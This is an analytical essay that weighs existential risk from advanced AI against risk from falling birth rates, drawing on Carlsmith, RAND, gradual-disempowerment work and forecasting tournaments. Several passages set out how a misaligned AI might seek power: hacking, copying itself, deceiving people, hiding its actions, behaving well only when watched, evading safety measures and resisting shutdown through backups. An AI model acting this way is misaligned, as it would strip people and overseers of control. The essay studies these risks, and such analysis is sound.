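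The reply is that premise 1 doesn't require an intelligence explosion. Carlsmith puts little weight on one, and Cappelen and colleagues note that millions of systems with only human intelligence might be dangerous if people put them in charge of much of the economy and its weapons. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence. Falling returns don't put a limit on progress either. Chips kept improving because the inputs grew, and a company whose researchers are AI systems can add researchers by adding computers. Nobody knows whether the inputs would grow fast enough. Thorstad gives good reasons to doubt that AI will go from human level to overwhelming superiority within days, and a slower rise would give people more time to react. His argument therefore weakens premise 4 more than premise 1.

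Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish what AI can do from how widely people use it, and expect use to spread over decades because organisations must rearrange their work around any new technology. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and production lines. In high-stakes fields, caution and regulation slow adoption further. On this view, even if an AI system could run an army, people may not let it do so for a long time.

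Slow adoption in hospitals and banks is less reassuring if AI companies adopt their own products quickly. A system can speed up AI research, or break into a computer network, before most of the economy has found a use for it. But Narayanan and Kapoor give a strong reason to doubt that AI will gain control within a few years simply by being put in charge of everything.

### Misaligned or misused

Developers train an AI system until it performs well by some measure, rather than writing its objectives into it, so they may neither control nor understand what it will pursue in other circumstances. Carlsmith claims that it may be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways, in any situation they actually encounter, than to build systems that would do so but still look attractive to use. He thought this a little less likely than not, and he doesn't claim that every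 powerful system will be misaligned.

Cappelen and colleagues add that humanity could survive if AI systems were merely indifferent to us and spent their time on abstract mathematics or left for space. They consider this unlikely for three reasons. Companies want AI workers that will advance their interests against those of rivals, so developers have no reason to aim for indifference. Even an indifferent system would need energy and materials that people also want, and might resist attempts to control it. Finally, if a system did leave for another planet, its developers would replace it with one they could use.

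There is some evidence of misalignment in existing systems. Cappelen and colleagues cite a list of almost 100 alignment failures from the AI company DeepMind, and a 2023 study in which Pan and colleagues observed power-seeking in some systems. They also doubt the best-known remedy, in which people compare pairs of answers and developers adjust the model towards the preferred ones. This may make a model easier to use, but it doesn't ensure that the goals it learns in training will carry over properly to new situations.

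Such evidence shows that AI systems sometimes behave in ways their developers didn't intend, but not that any system has tried to gain lasting power over humanity. Misbehaviour in a research experiment is far below Carlsmith's threshold for high-impact failures, which is over a trillion dollars of damage, or about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina.

Companies also have strong reasons not to release products that disobey, since they could face lawsuits, regulators and angry customers. Ordinary testing should reveal many problems before release. Carlsmith gives this a lot of weight. But the protection depends on even the least cautious developer taking enough care, and on tests that can catch a system that behaves well only while being watched.

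Solving alignment would not prevent misuse, since an obedient system would also obey terrorists. Cappelen and colleagues therefore say that a technical plateau would have to keep AI too weak to destroy humanity, whether by itself or when used by terrorists.

### From seeking power to having it

A system with a reason to seek power may fail to get any. Carlsmith lists methods that a misaligned system might use, including hacking, making or stealing money, running copies of itself on more computers, hiring or deceiving people, manipulating politics and developing weapons. All of these methods have limits. By the time such a system exists, defenders will have better cybersecurity and AI systems of their own. Chip factories cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide. A system that outperforms the best individual scientist may still be less capable than a whole government with good tools.

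Many misaligned AI systems could compete and bargain with one another while people lost influence over all of them, so a catastrophe does not require any single system to conquer the world. Carlsmith compares our position with that of chimpanzees, who have no say in what happens to the world even though no single human or institution rules it.

The RAND Corporation, a research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, has examined the most extreme version of premise 3, in which AI kills everyone. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. Their hypothesis was that no one could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed, and they tried to disprove it.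 They did not consider whether AI would want to kill everyone, only whether it could do so by nuclear war, by disease or by changing the climate.

They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would survive, because the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs and the fallout could not cover all usable farmland.

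Disease was a more plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The RAND team thought a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it reached, but AI would also have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the RAND report, the team could not tell whether extinction by this route was likely and could not rule it out.

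Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. According to The Sociable, the RAND team called this a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of its hypothesis, though it was unclear what AI would contribute.

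In all three scenarios, Vermeer's team concluded, AI would need to:

- have the objective of causing extinction
- control the relevant physical systems, such as chemical plants
- persuade people to help, and also hide its actions for long enough to succeed
- keep itself running after the people who maintain it were dead.

Vermeer thinks that somebody could create a system with all four abilities, perhaps unintentionally, but that extinction would be immensely hard to cause and could not happen by accident.

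The study is useful evidence against the assumption that a clever enough AI could easily cause human extinction. Its main limits are that it covers only methods people already understand and mostly considers them one at a time. The RAND team acknowledged that a capable attacker might combine methods, for instance by aiming nuclear weapons at the survivors of a pandemic. It also warned that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, the same concern that makes depopulation a possible risk factor.

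The other limit, which matters more for premise 3, is that RAND studied how AI might kill everyone while people still run the world. Much of the difficulty comes from having to act in secret and outlast human maintainers. An AI that had already gained control would have neither problem, a point made in one reply to RAND on the LessWrong page of Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. Such a system could order some people to kill others, as many governments have done, and would have no reason to hurry. Three of RAND's four requirements, all but the wish to kill, are also roughly what a system would need to take power and keep it. The argument requires only disempowerment, which is therefore easier to achieve than extinction.

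### Whether people would stop it

Carlsmith expects warning signs before any AI system could threaten humanity as a whole. AI systems might first steal money, seize infrastructure or manipulate large numbers of people, and each incident could lead to recalls, new laws and treaties. People have held back from tempting technologies before. Accidents at nuclear power stations contributed to a large reduction in nuclear power use in the United States, and the world has largely refrained from cloning humans. If such corrections come fast enough, premise 4 is false.

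People may not act in time to prevent a catastrophe. If AI does most AI research, its abilities could grow faster than governments can learn to handle them. Safer systems may cost more or do less, so careful developers could fall behind careless ones. A system could behave well for years after its release and act against humans only when something else, perhaps an attack by another AI, had weakened their defences. People also sometimes respond slowly to dangers they see clearly, as they have with climate change.

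Cappelen and colleagues doubt that humanity would agree on a ban. Many people don't believe that AI is an existential threat, those who build it expect great rewards, and any country that stops may only hand the lead to a rival. An accident could change this, but small accidents, which are likely, persuade few people, while one that killed half of humanity would surely persuade the survivors but is much less likely. The public would also have to blame AI itself and believe that no small fix could prevent another accident. If an AI system escaped from a test and attacked another company's computers, for example, many people might think that isolating test systems better would be enough.

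This leads them to the uncomfortable thought that preventing a small AI disaster could allow a much larger one. Suppose that in 2030 a safety measure stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because nothing happens, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system that can evade the measure destroys humanity. They accept that this doesn't justify letting any particular accident happen, since the accident would certainly cause harm but might not lead to a ban. They advise preparing so that if an accident does occur, governments respond with serious restrictions.

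Without a ban, people must rely on oversight. Cappelen et al. argue that every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or an off switch, and that small risks accumulate. They add that new abilities will sometimes appear before anyone has learned to control them. This is a good argument that oversight cannot protect humanity indefinitely, but it is weak evidence that catastrophe is near. If the risk were, hypothetically, a constant 0.1% a year, the chance of catastrophe would be 63% over a thousand years but only about 5% over fifty.

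### Permanent loss without extinction

Extinction is obviously permanent. The permanence of disempowerment needs an argument, because people have overthrown a great many rulers.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that even the worst governments in history have needed people to grow food, fight and pay taxes. This gave people some influence, and systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. A government or economy that ran on AI would not depend on people in this way. Carlsmith adds that misaligned systems with long-term goals would have reasons to keep increasing their power once they had some. He imagines one with so many backup copies that removing it would require something as drastic as shutting down the internet or destroying every computer.

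These arguments make lasting disempowerment plausible, but they can't show that it would be permanent. AI rulers might fight one another or break down in ways nobody can foresee, and experiments on present systems can't show what would happen centuries after a takeover. Premise 5 is an extrapolation, as is the claim that falling birth rates would never recover.

Someone could also accept that disempowerment would be permanent but deny that it would be a catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues describe a future in which AI takes over world government and otherwise leaves people to flourish. They count this as survival because people would still make meaningful choices in their own lives. Under the definition given earlier, whether this would be an existential catastrophe depends on how much of humanity's potential would remain if AI decided humanity's future. Carlsmith is nearly certain that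 too little would remain. But he doesn't think humans have a deep right to rule over AI, and he says sharing power with it may eventually be the right choice, as long as we understand that choice and make it deliberately.

Carlsmith doubts the argument that AI rulers would create an excellent future without us because any sufficiently intelligent being comes to see what is good. If programmers build a system that tries to lose at chess, making it more intelligent will make it better at losing, but won't lead it to discover that it ought to win. Intelligent humans have also committed many atrocities.

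### The slow route

The argument can also be made without assuming a struggle in which AI systems seize power and people try to stop them. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) calls the usual picture "decisive", meaning that one overwhelming event kills humanity or ruins its prospects. Ord takes this view when he describes an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". In the alternative, "accumulative" picture, many smaller harms build up until they pass a critical threshold.

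*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises the harms Kasirzadeh has in mind: manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights. None would be existential alone, but together they would wear down a society's ability to absorb shocks, until a sequence of crises it could once have survived caused an irreversible collapse.

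Kulveit and colleagues describe a process they call gradual disempowerment, which doesn't require AI systems to seek power or suddenly become much more capable. They argue that economies, governments and cultures currently serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because these systems need people to function. For example, a customer can buy a cup of coffee because thousands of farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and because she has earned some herself. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of economic output.

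If AI does the work more cheaply, less money goes to workers, and companies have less reason to make what workers want. Firms that insist on human supervision lose business to those that don't. Students and employers, expecting automation, spend less on training, which makes people even less competitive. A government funded by taxes from AI companies depends less on its citizens and has less reason to listen to them. Voters could demand protection, but the companies that gain from automation could use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion.

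Kulveit and his co-authors distinguish two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps through state benefits or shares in AI companies, while economic activity increasingly serves purposes unrelated to them. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and materials. Only absolute disempowerment threatens lives, but in either case people could permanently lose control over humanity's future.

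Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks that both accounts leave out society's reaction. In each, every feedback loop makes things worse, and people slide towards disaster without serious opposition. He expects people to notice what is happening and respond with mass movements and political conflict. He also expects large differences between countries. Any of these might slow the process or reverse it. He suspects, too, that fear of advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology itself does.

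This is a serious criticism, and it makes a smooth, unopposed decline hard to believe. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and they argue that votes, strikes and purchases would be losing their force just as people used them to resist. Conflict could also end badly, for example if a government used AI to suppress it. Jedlička shows that people would have many chances to stop a gradual decline, but not that they would take one. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor predict would delay the danger but not remove it.

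If AI causes a catastrophe slowly, through gradual disempowerment, the risk looks much more like population decline. It is neither sudden nor sharp by Ord's tests, since people would have years of warning from changes in wages, tax revenues and elections. It would result from millions of decisions that seem reasonable to the people making them, much as a population shrinks because couples choose to have one child or none. Anyone who ranks depopulation low because people would have time to notice and respond should discount gradual disempowerment for the same reason.

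Gradual disempowerment still differs from depopulation in two ways. If AI keeps improving at close to its recent pace, disempowerment could be complete within decades, whereas depopulation would take centuries to bring humanity near extinction. People would also become less able to correct disempowerment as it progressed, because they would be losing the economic and political power to do so. A shrinking population might have fewer resources, but each generation would still govern itself and could still try to raise the birth rate.

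## Estimates of how likely and how soon

Ord's figures in *The Precipice* are probably the best-known numerical estimates of existential risk. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports that he puts the total risk over the next hundred years at one in six and the risk from AI at one in ten. He puts engineered pandemics at one in thirty, and nuclear war and climate change at one in 1,000 each. If the risks are independent, eliminating the AI risk would cut the total from about 17% to about 7%, so AI accounts for more than half of the total.

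Ord warned that any of these figures could easily be three times too high or too low. The scope of his figure for AI is also unclear. He calls the risk "unaligned AI" and mostly discusses a system that seizes control, but he also mentions misuse and a gradual shift to a world run by machines.

Carlsmith reached his estimate by multiplying the probabilities of several steps, which Hadshar sets out. He thought it 65% likely that AI systems able to plan and seek power would be feasible by 2070. Assuming each earlier step held, he put the chance of strong incentives to build them at 80%, the chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones at 40%, and the chance that some would do over a trillion dollars of damage at 65%. Together these give about 14%. He expected a little over a third of those cases to end in existential catastrophe, so his overall estimate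 was 5%. In 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

Most other estimates come from groups. AI Impacts, a research project, has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller exercise in 2023, and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports answers from its standing panel of experts. In February 2026, organisers polled attendees at the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field.

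| Who gave the estimate | When | Outcome | By | Estimate (median for groups) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe, any cause | 2120 | 17% |
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 2120 | 10% |
| Carlsmith | 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | 5% |
| Tournament: 29 AI experts | 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 3% |
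| Tournament: 88 superforecasters | 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament: 30 AI experts | 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 12% |
| Tournament: 88 superforecasters | 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2.13% |
| 11 participants concerned about AI | 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | 20% |
| 11 participants sceptical about AI risk | 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | 0.12% |
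| AI Impacts: AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, from AI | No date | 5% |
| 59 summit attendees | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | 25% |
| Standing panel: experts | 2026 | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

The estimates also cover different outcomes. Tournament participants could not count AI rule over eight billion powerless people as extinction, but Ord would call it an existential catastrophe if the loss of control was permanent. The experts' 3% may therefore be closer to Ord's 10% than it looks. The 10% death toll is also a high threshold. Scott Alexander points out in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) that the Black Death and Genghis Khan's armies each killed about a fifth of humanity, but over decades.

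The ranking of two risks can reverse depending on the outcome being forecast. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but AI about five times as likely to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%). Alexander suggests this may be because AI could hunt down survivors.

Headlines about "catastrophic" AI risk often refer to events much milder than an existential threat. In *Prioritizing risks from AI* (2026), 272 experts gave at least 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The study counted a financial loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost.

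The 2026 panel also expects smaller disasters. Its median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, and its median superforecaster gave 70%. Such an event would make a later catastrophe less sharp in Ord's sense, because people would have had a warning.

### An argument that changed few minds

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology, climate and existential risk, and 89 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about near-term politics and economics. Participants made forecasts alone, then in separate teams of specialists and superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's reasoning. The organisers paid prizes for good written arguments as well as for accuracy.

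The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay the most accurate forecaster, so they used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock 2022) recommends this method where feedback is slow. Each participant gives her own probability and also predicts what the other experts and superforecasters will answer. Her score is higher the closer her predictions are to their actual answers. There is some evidence that people who do well at this also make better short-range forecasts.

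The best scorers were less worried about AI. The top fifth of superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts put it at 0.24%. These figures are weaker support for low estimates than they seem. Hadshar notes that superforecasters scored better because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group whose members often discuss forecasts with one another. The top fifth of AI experts was also only five people.

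Morris, writing with the organisers, says they had expected debate to bring the two sides together. But participants disagreed about extinction from AI nearly as much at the end as at the start. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no result will arrive soon enough to show they were wrong. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were. This is some evidence against the high estimates, but it doesn't explain why the superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts either.

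The debate may have been poor. Alexander quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who worried about AI, as saying that the organisers spread everyone's attention over 59 questions and that he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Many superforecasters told McCluskey that recent progress was hype. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Alexander lowered his estimate of the risk of extinction from AI only from 33% to 20–25% after seeing the results.

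In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters and experts estimated the risk of extinction on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could cheaply replace human labour, arrives by 2070. Superforecasters raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was still six times as high, which suggests that the two groups disagreed about more than whether AI would become powerful. For extinction by 2200, the estimates were 3% and 7%, so the experts' was only a little over twice as high. Some of the disagreement therefore seems to be about how soon after its arrival AI might become lethal, although only 23 experts answered and the wording differed slightly from the tournament's.

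### When powerful AI might arrive

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are separate from forecasts of catastrophe, and they vary just as much. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) that its median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, has separate questions for a weaker and a stronger form of general AI.

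| Who answered | When | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts: AI researchers | 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts: AI researchers | 2023 | Every occupation can be fully automated | 2116 |
| 59 summit attendees | February 2026 | AI can fully automate over 90% of the jobs of 2025 | 2033 |
| Standing panel: experts | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
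| Metaculus: about 1,800 users | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI exists | August 2028 |
| Metaculus: about 1,900 users | July 2026 | The first general AI system exists | October 2032 |

The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, but the experts think there is a one-in-five chance that it won't. Their estimates therefore imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (50% of 80%), and the chance passes 50% only at some later date.

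Different definitions explain much of the spread. The panel's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, whereas "weakly general" AI only has to pass a short list of tests. Metaculus's stronger question also requires a robot that can assemble a complicated model car. Several summit attendees said they would have given earlier dates if the question had excluded physical jobs, and one said the difference would have been one to three years.

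But a difference in definition can't justify the 69 years between the two AI Impacts dates. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. Researchers gave a much later date simply because AI Impacts asked about occupations instead of tasks, which suggests that many of them had no settled view. The date for every task also moved thirteen years in just one year, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

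Individual forecasters can be just as uncertain. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a group known for predicting very fast progress, gave a 10% chance that artificial superintelligence would arrive by 2027 and a 90% chance that it would arrive by 2195. The corresponding years for his colleague Eli Lifland were 2028 and 2165.

### How far to trust the numbers

Humanity has survived about 2,000 centuries of asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars, so Ord argues that these natural hazards together pose a risk of less than one in 2,000 per century. There is no such record for AI. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* calls the measurement of existential risks speculative. Experts and superforecasters in the tournament gave similar answers about global warming, where they had plenty of data, but disagreed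 about events that had never happened. The Notre Dame reviewer thinks a sufficiently sceptical reader could put the total risk at one in 1,000 instead of Ord's one in six.

The wording of a question can affect people's estimates more than their knowledge of the subject does. When the tournament's organisers asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When they asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events, it was one in 30 million. Wording would probably sway people who work with probabilities less, but nobody has shown how much less. Morris says that people tend to treat tiny probabilities as zero until someone asks about them, and then to exaggerate them. It isn't clear that forecasters can tell a chance of 0.001% from one of 0.000001%.

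Respondents also select themselves. People who fear AI are more likely to attend a summit on existential risk, so the 25% figure from the summit is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe. About 42% of the tournament's specialists had been to a meeting of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to its 2023 survey and only 2,778 took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main professional association, declined because he thought many of the questions presupposed the danger.

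Sceptics are also a self-selected group, and many of them won't give a number. When Thorstad had to give one in 2021, he put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 0.00002%. Carlsmith's estimate for the same date is 5%, which is 250,000 times as high.

Forecasters might earn trust in their long-range forecasts by being right about nearer events. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk forecast?* cites a literature review that found no good data on long-range forecasters and no way to know whether short-range skill carries over to long-range questions. The tournament has since produced a little evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 questions to resolve. Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and people with accurate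 short-range forecasts were neither more nor less worried about the long run. Individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that predicts no change.

Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, while specialists gave them 24.6%.

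This is a reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress, including the superforecasters' 1% chance that AGI would exist by 2030. It is a weaker reason to raise estimates of catastrophe, because someone who underestimates how quickly AI improves can still be right that it won't kill anyone. But the 2026 panel's experts put the risk of a catastrophe by 2100 five times higher if progress is rapid, mainly because governments and the public would have less time to adapt. A forecaster who agrees with them, and who has been surprised by the pace since 2022, should probably raise their estimate of the risk. Metaculus users raised their estimate of an AI catastrophe from 6% to 15% between the summers of 2022 and 2023. When the organisers called back a few tournament participants in May 2023, most kept their original answers.

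### Why anyone needs a number

Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates this uncertain, with so little evidence behind them, shouldn't guide policy. The usual reply is that every decision depends on some probability, even if no one states it. A government that spends nothing on AI safety, for example, is acting as if the risk were too small, or too hard to reduce, to be worth the money.

A decision rarely needs an exact probability. If a safety measure is worth its cost whenever the risk of an AI catastrophe this century is above 0.1%, the disagreement between experts and superforecasters doesn't matter, because every estimate in the first table is above that threshold. If a much more expensive measure, such as a long halt to AI research, is worth it only above 5%, the disagreement matters a great deal. The estimates are therefore good enough to justify cheap precautions, but too unreliable to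 settle whether drastic ones are worthwhile.

The tournament's participants seem to have reasoned in a similar way. When asked to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when they had to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these risks. They apparently thought AI was neglected, even though they put the risk at less than one in 200.

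### No common scale for AI and birth rates

None of the expert surveys in the table asked about depopulation as a cause of extinction. Ord's estimate of one in 1,000 for environmental dangers includes overpopulation, but his table doesn't list depopulation. The tournament did ask about extinction from any cause by 2100, and *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives medians of 6% for specialists and 1% for superforecasters. Low birth rates could not bring humanity near extinction by then, so they can account for little of these totals.

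A 2023 YouGov poll comes closest to a direct comparison. Of the Americans who answered, 44% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 36% thought the same of a global inability to have children. Both were well below nuclear war, at 70%. But the poll set no deadline and didn't ask for percentages, and being unable to have children is different from choosing to have fewer. Demographers publish probabilities for future population, but they derive them from models of births and deaths.

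No one has used a single expert method to estimate the risks from AI and falling birth rates on the same scale. A fair question would have to cover several centuries, which is several times further ahead than the tournament asked forecasters to look. Forecasters have no proven skill even over the tournament's shorter period.

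## How far the population could fall, and whether it would recover

Population projections have a better record than forecasts of AI. *With a Whimper* is a paper by Michael Geruso and Dean Spears, economists at the University of Texas at Austin who want longtermists to take depopulation seriously. It reports that in 1990 the United Nations projected 8.5 billion people for 2025, about 3.6% too many, and that its 1968 projection for 2000 was off by 4.6%. Those projections were made 35 and 32 years ahead, and many of the people they counted were already alive. Extinction through low birth rates would take many centuries, and nobody has a record of predicting births that far ahead.

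### When growth will end

The UN's central projection has the world population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and slipping to 10.2 billion by 2100 (IISD, *Global population to peak this century*). Fertility falls from 2.25 children per woman in 2024 to 1.84 in 2100 (Swanson and Tayman, *Human Extinction*, 2025). The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. That edition is the latest, and the next will not appear until 2027 (The Overpopulation Project, *World Population Day 2026 offers little cheer*, 2026).

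Two other widely used projections expect an earlier peak. Geruso and Spears report that, as of 2023, the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria put the peak in the 2070s and fertility in 2100 at 1.67, while the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) in Seattle put the peak in the 2060s and fertility in 2100 at 1.66. *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* (Dougan, 2026) gives the IHME peak as 9.73 billion people in 2064, falling to 8.79 billion by 2100.

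These groups disagree mainly about whether very low fertility will recover a little. In 2023, 44 of the populations in *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) had fewer than 1.5 children per woman. The UN projects that nine of them will be back at 1.5 or higher by 2038, while the paper's neural network projects that none will. According to AEI's *The global fertility crisis is worse than you think*, the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde thinks the rebounds in the UN's projections, such as South Korea's, make little sense.

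Recent figures support the more pessimistic forecasts. China had 5.6 births per thousand people in 2025, below the 6.2 the UN had expected but above the 4.7 in its low scenario, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026). In that low scenario, the world's population peaks at 8.9 billion in 2053 and falls to 7.0 billion by 2100, over a billion fewer than today. Scott Alexander's claim that the population will stay above its present level for centuries now looks doubtful.

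Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, expect something close to the low scenario, with a peak of about nine billion in 2056. They think the world has probably just fallen below replacement fertility, which they put at about 2.2 because death rates are higher in poor countries. They fitted a statistical model to 236 countries and territories and found a country-specific downward trend in fertility in 219 of them, with no sign of levelling off in any. The recent fall has been concentrated in poorer countries and among less educated women. Mexico's fertility rate (1.51) is lower than that of non-Hispanic white women in the United States (1.57), though its income per person is little more than a quarter of the American figure.

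### How a projection works

Nearly all of these projections use the cohort-component method. A cohort is a group of people with the same birth year or years, and the components are births, deaths and migration. The calculation goes like this:

1. Count the people of each age and sex.
2. Apply death rates for each age, and move the survivors up to the next age group.
3. Apply birth rates for each age to the women, and enter the babies as the new youngest group.
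4. Add immigrants and subtract emigrants. For the world as a whole, this step drops out.
5. Repeat until the final year.

Hardly anyone disputes the arithmetic of population projections. The results depend on the assumed rates, above all future fertility. IHME, for example, treats women's education and access to contraception as the two main influences on fertility (*Fertility, mortality, migration, and population scenarios for 195 countries and territories*).

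The method also shows where population momentum comes from. Imagine a country where everyone lives to 90 and past growth has left many more young people than old. Fertility suddenly falls, so that each new generation is 80% as large as the one before. The table gives the population in millions.

| | Aged 0–29 | Aged 30–59 | Aged 60–89 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 70 | 40 | 210 |
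| After 30 years | 80 | 100 | 70 | 250 |
| After 60 years | 64 | 80 | 100 | 244 |
| After 90 years | 51 | 64 | 80 | 195 |
| After 120 years | 41 | 51 | 64 | 156 |

Births fall at once, but the total population rises for thirty years and is still above its starting level after sixty, because the large young generation replaces a much smaller one as it ages. In reality, longer lives add to the effect, as the demographer Frank Swiaczny points out in dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*.

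Momentum can also prolong a decline. If fertility in the imaginary country returned to replacement after 120 years, the population would still shrink from 156 million to 123 million before stabilizing, because the generation having children would be so small. To grow again, the country would need fertility above replacement.

### The Spike

The UN's projections stop at 2100. Geruso and Spears use an earlier edition of those projections up to that year, then assume that every country's fertility converges to a single level. Their main example is 1.66 children per woman, the American rate in 2020, which they chose because it is familiar, not as a prediction. About 38% of people already live in countries at or below that rate.

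At a fertility rate of 1.66, births would fall from about 140 million a year in 2022 to below 20 million by 2345 and below 10 million by 2445. The world last had so few births around 800 BCE. On a graph covering all of recorded history, annual births rise steeply, peak in 2014 and then fall steeply. Geruso and Spears call this shape the Spike in their 2025 book, *After the Spike*.

About 120 billion people have been born so far. On this path fewer than 30 billion births remain, so more than four-fifths of all the people who will ever live have already been born. The total is finite because each generation is smaller than the last by the same proportion. Geruso and Spears put replacement fertility at 2.05 births per woman in a world where few children die, so at 1.66 each generation is 1.66 ÷ 2.05, or 81%, of the size of the last. At today's rate, roughly four billion people are born per thirty-year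 generation. If fertility fell to 1.66 immediately, births would total 4 ÷ (1 − 0.81), or about 21 billion. The projection is higher because fertility stays above 1.66 until 2100.

Other long-run levels give these dates:

| Children per woman in the long run | Share of people in 2023 living in countries at or below this level | Births fall below 20 million a year | Births fall below 10 million a year | Share of all human births already past |
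|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 43% | 2495 | 2660 | 77% |
| 1.66 | 38% | 2345 | 2445 | 82% |
| 1.5 | 25% | 2275 | 2345 | 85% |
| 1.2 | 19% | 2240 | 2280 | 86% |
| 1.0 | 1% | 2235 | 2270 | 86% |

Geruso and Spears conclude that the exact fertility rate hardly matters, since any rate much below two gives the same Spike. That is true of the number of births still to come, but a rate of 1.8 allows 215 more years to respond than a rate of 1.66. At 1.8, a population takes about 160 years to halve, compared with about 100 years at 1.66 and 40 at 1.2.

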